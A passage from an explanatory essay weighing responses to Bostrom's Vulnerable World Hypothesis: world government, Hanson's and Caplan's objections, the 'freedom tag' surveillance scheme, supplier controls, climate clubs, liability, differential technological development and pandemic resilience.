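Separate governments also make different mistakes. In February 2020, South Korea had a working coronavirus test while the United States was sending out faulty ones. If a single world agency had chosen the test, a fault in it could have delayed testing in every country. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a bad one might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. A federal singleton could leave most choices to its regions, but it would still need central control over the technologies that could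 destroy everyone.

### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should also look for unfamiliar harms. Bostrom can fairly answer that he is offering one consideration and does not reach an overall verdict.

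Hanson also asks for evidence that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computers. Many people in the technology industry were saying so, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, the philosopher who helped analyse the unilateralist's curse, had plotted an index of weapons' lethality. It rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

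This is good evidence against the claim that the danger from individuals has been rising steadily, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one discovery that breaks the pattern. Cost figures can also mislead. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that thieves don't pay what a bomb cost to build, and someone who copies an AI model's weights doesn't pay what the model cost to train.

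Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around extreme cases tend to work badly elsewhere. It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely disaster that government might cause. The warning applies equally to Caplan's thousand-year tyranny and Bostrom's easy nukes.

### Getting there

Even a good singleton might not be worth trying to build. One commenter under Armstrong's post thinks the world could not create one without war or a massive worldwide campaign of propaganda or education. A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable has reason to attack while it still can, even if the rival promises to rule kindly.

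The attempt to create a singleton therefore needs to be judged separately from the singleton itself. Suppose a working singleton would bring a net benefit equal to cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and an attempt to create one has a 20% chance of success. The expected benefit of trying is then 2 percentage points. If trying raises the chance of an equally bad war by more than that, it does more harm than good.

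Caplan describes how a world government could form peacefully. The countries of the European Union have moved perhaps halfway to a regional government, other regions may copy them, and the unions could merge over centuries. That would probably be too slow for a danger that arrives within decades. Bostrom has suggested a faster route, in which one country or bloc uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan thinks modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for this to work. The short lag between the best closed AI models and the best open ones supports his view, unless a lead of a few months turns out to be decisive.

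### Attackers and defenders

Bostrom's case for policing individuals assumes that some of them want mass destruction. Most violent groups want something that the end of civilisation would deny them, such as territory or power, so governments can bargain with them or deter them. Probably far fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and many of them would struggle to organise a difficult project. This lowers the risk from weapons that require skill or teamwork, but a handful of such people would be enough to cause mass destruction if one person could easily use the weapon alone.

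The number of attackers may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism turns people against humanity, so heavy surveillance could enlarge the threat it is meant to contain. His main illustration is weak evidence because it comes from a novel, Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a character invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. Bostrom also calculates that halving the number of attackers does little to lower the risk, so doubling it should do little to raise the risk.

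Critics also question whether defence must lag behind attack. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give an example from computing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programs have been better than people at finding software weaknesses for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Early in the change, however, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

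The computing example is encouraging for defence against cyberattacks but much less so for defence against germs, because software companies can send a repair to millions of machines and nobody can do that with human immune systems. COVID-19 showed that even a vaccine that scientists design within days can take more than a year to reach most people in poor countries.

### A camera around every neck

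In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scheme, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck and may take it off only where other sensors monitor them. When AI flags something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can hide faces and names unless investigators need them.

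The mocking names suggest that Bostrom doesn't expect readers to like this. He thinks savings on ordinary crime could more than cover the cost. At his figure of $140 per person, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year for 8.2 billion people. But he only supposes that the cost might fall to $140, and he doesn't break down what the money would buy.

False alarms could make the system much more expensive. Suppose each one takes an officer five minutes. If the AI wrongly flags each wearer once a year, the world would need about 380,000 full-time officers. At one false alarm per wearer a day, it would need about 140 million, and paying each of them $10,000 a year would cost more than the entire budget.

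Cameras may also be poor at spotting someone making a biological weapon, the danger that worries Bostrom most. A biologist making a weapon and one making a vaccine both move small amounts of clear liquid between tubes. Telling them apart requires knowing which DNA is in the tubes, and checking DNA orders can reveal some of that without filming anyone's home.

Bostrom acknowledges that, apart from its financial cost, such a system could help despots resist rebellion, and that people who feel permanently on the record might become bland and conventional. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, but leaves open how likely that is to work. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic.

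Governments would run the tags, so the tags would do little to stop a government's own weapons programme. Biopreparat, for example, was a Soviet state bioweapons programme, and Soviet officials monitoring the tags would have had little reason to report it. Bostrom accepts that stronger domestic control could even worsen conflict between states.

### Suppliers, clubs and lawsuits

Bostrom suggests that it may be prudent for anyone who wants to stabilise the world to start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological equipment and checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. Controls on a few suppliers work against the threat he calls "easy nukes", in which small groups gain the means of mass destruction, as long as the weapon needs something scarce. They would be useless if it needed only glass and a battery. Such controls can also slow a "safe first strike" race,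 in which a few powerful actors are tempted to do something devastating, but only if the governments that control the suppliers agree to use the controls for that purpose.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single choke point. One breakthrough that made AI models much cheaper to train could defeat it. They think export controls on chips can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. Yet they support screening DNA orders, which also depends on a choke point. Their objection is strongest when a choke point is the only defence.

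A club of willing states could act without waiting for the rest. *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems*, a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, argues that agreement among a few major powers can often replace a world government. Its example is greenhouse gases, which come mostly from the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China. Members can also penalise outsiders through trade, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus used a model and found that small trade penalties on outsiders could sustain a large club of states making deep emissions cuts.

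Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods a year to club members, who charge outsiders a 5% tariff. Staying out costs it up to $5 billion a year, so it should join if obeying the rules costs $2 billion. A tariff like this might be enough to spread DNA screening. But if the country's government believes that leading in AI is worth $500 billion a year, even losing all of those exports would not persuade it to join.

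Clubs are therefore best suited to the "worse global warming" type, in which many people each do a little harm. They also help with "easy nukes" by giving reluctant states a reason to police their own territory, but one capable state that stays out can undo the protection this provides. They leave most of the "safe first strike" problem unsolved, because the states they would have to restrain are strong enough to ignore a tariff.

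Legal liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a product has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the sum insured.

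Liability is suited to cases where a careless supplier contributes to an "easy nukes" attack. It could also encourage risk assessments that might reveal a hidden danger of the "surprising strangelets" type. But it doesn't deter an attacker who wants to die in the attack, and courts can seldom make a foreign government pay.

### Choosing what to invent first

Bostrom has long argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order matters even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a good air filter is more useful if it is available before an engineered germ. He would discourage research on separating uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power can't make up for easier bomb-making. He would fund better ways to monitor outbreaks or find secret weapons programmes.

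The two parts of the policy pose very different cooperation problems. Slowing a technology requires every capable country to hold back, which is the weakest-link problem again. Speeding up a defence can be a best-shot problem, which one rich government can solve alone. In practice, speeding up defences is much more promising.

This approach could reduce any of the four types of danger, but only if someone can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Ćirković thinks researchers should try to map the possible technologies and how they depend on one another. Such a map would also be useful to an attacker, and the least predictable discoveries would be the hardest to map. Bostrom adds that inventing technologies in a better order offers no lasting solution where destruction keeps its advantage after both sides' technology has matured.

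### Surviving the attack

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks and proposes making it central. Kapoor and his colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think defences must work even when an attacker has such a model. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy.

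Several modest defences can combine into a strong one against a pandemic. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner indoor air cuts transmission by 40%, that number falls to 1.8. If testing and isolation cut what remains by 45%, it falls to 0.99, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. Early detection makes every later step easier, because when cases double every three days, an outbreak found three weeks sooner has 1/128 as many cases. CEPI, one of the vaccine-funding bodies behind COVAX, aims to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days.

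These measures work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, so countries can use them before establishing its origin. They also protect the country that pays for them, even if its neighbours do nothing. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries better prepared for recurring AI accidents could outperform those that win the race to develop the technology. If so, even rivals would have a self-interested reason to build resilience.

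Governments still neglect it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes this to how many people have to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must work together, and hospitals and power companies must use the help. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, and it feels more satisfying because it puts the burden on the firms that create the risk.

Resilience protects against much of the "easy nukes" type when the weapon is a germ that spreads in a familiar way. It would do less against a germ that infected people silently for months, or against several germs released at once. It can reduce the harm from "worse global warming", but it offers little protection from a nuclear first strike or from a superintelligent machine that its makers can't control.

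These alternatives therefore protect least against the "safe first strike" type. The best remaining hope is an agreement among the few governments involved, which would need a way to check compliance. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the United States speed up work on verification technology now, so that distrustful governments could make such an agreement later. They also want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. Better verification would help only if the governments wanted an agreement, but it would cost far less than a world government and be much easier to abandon if it failed.
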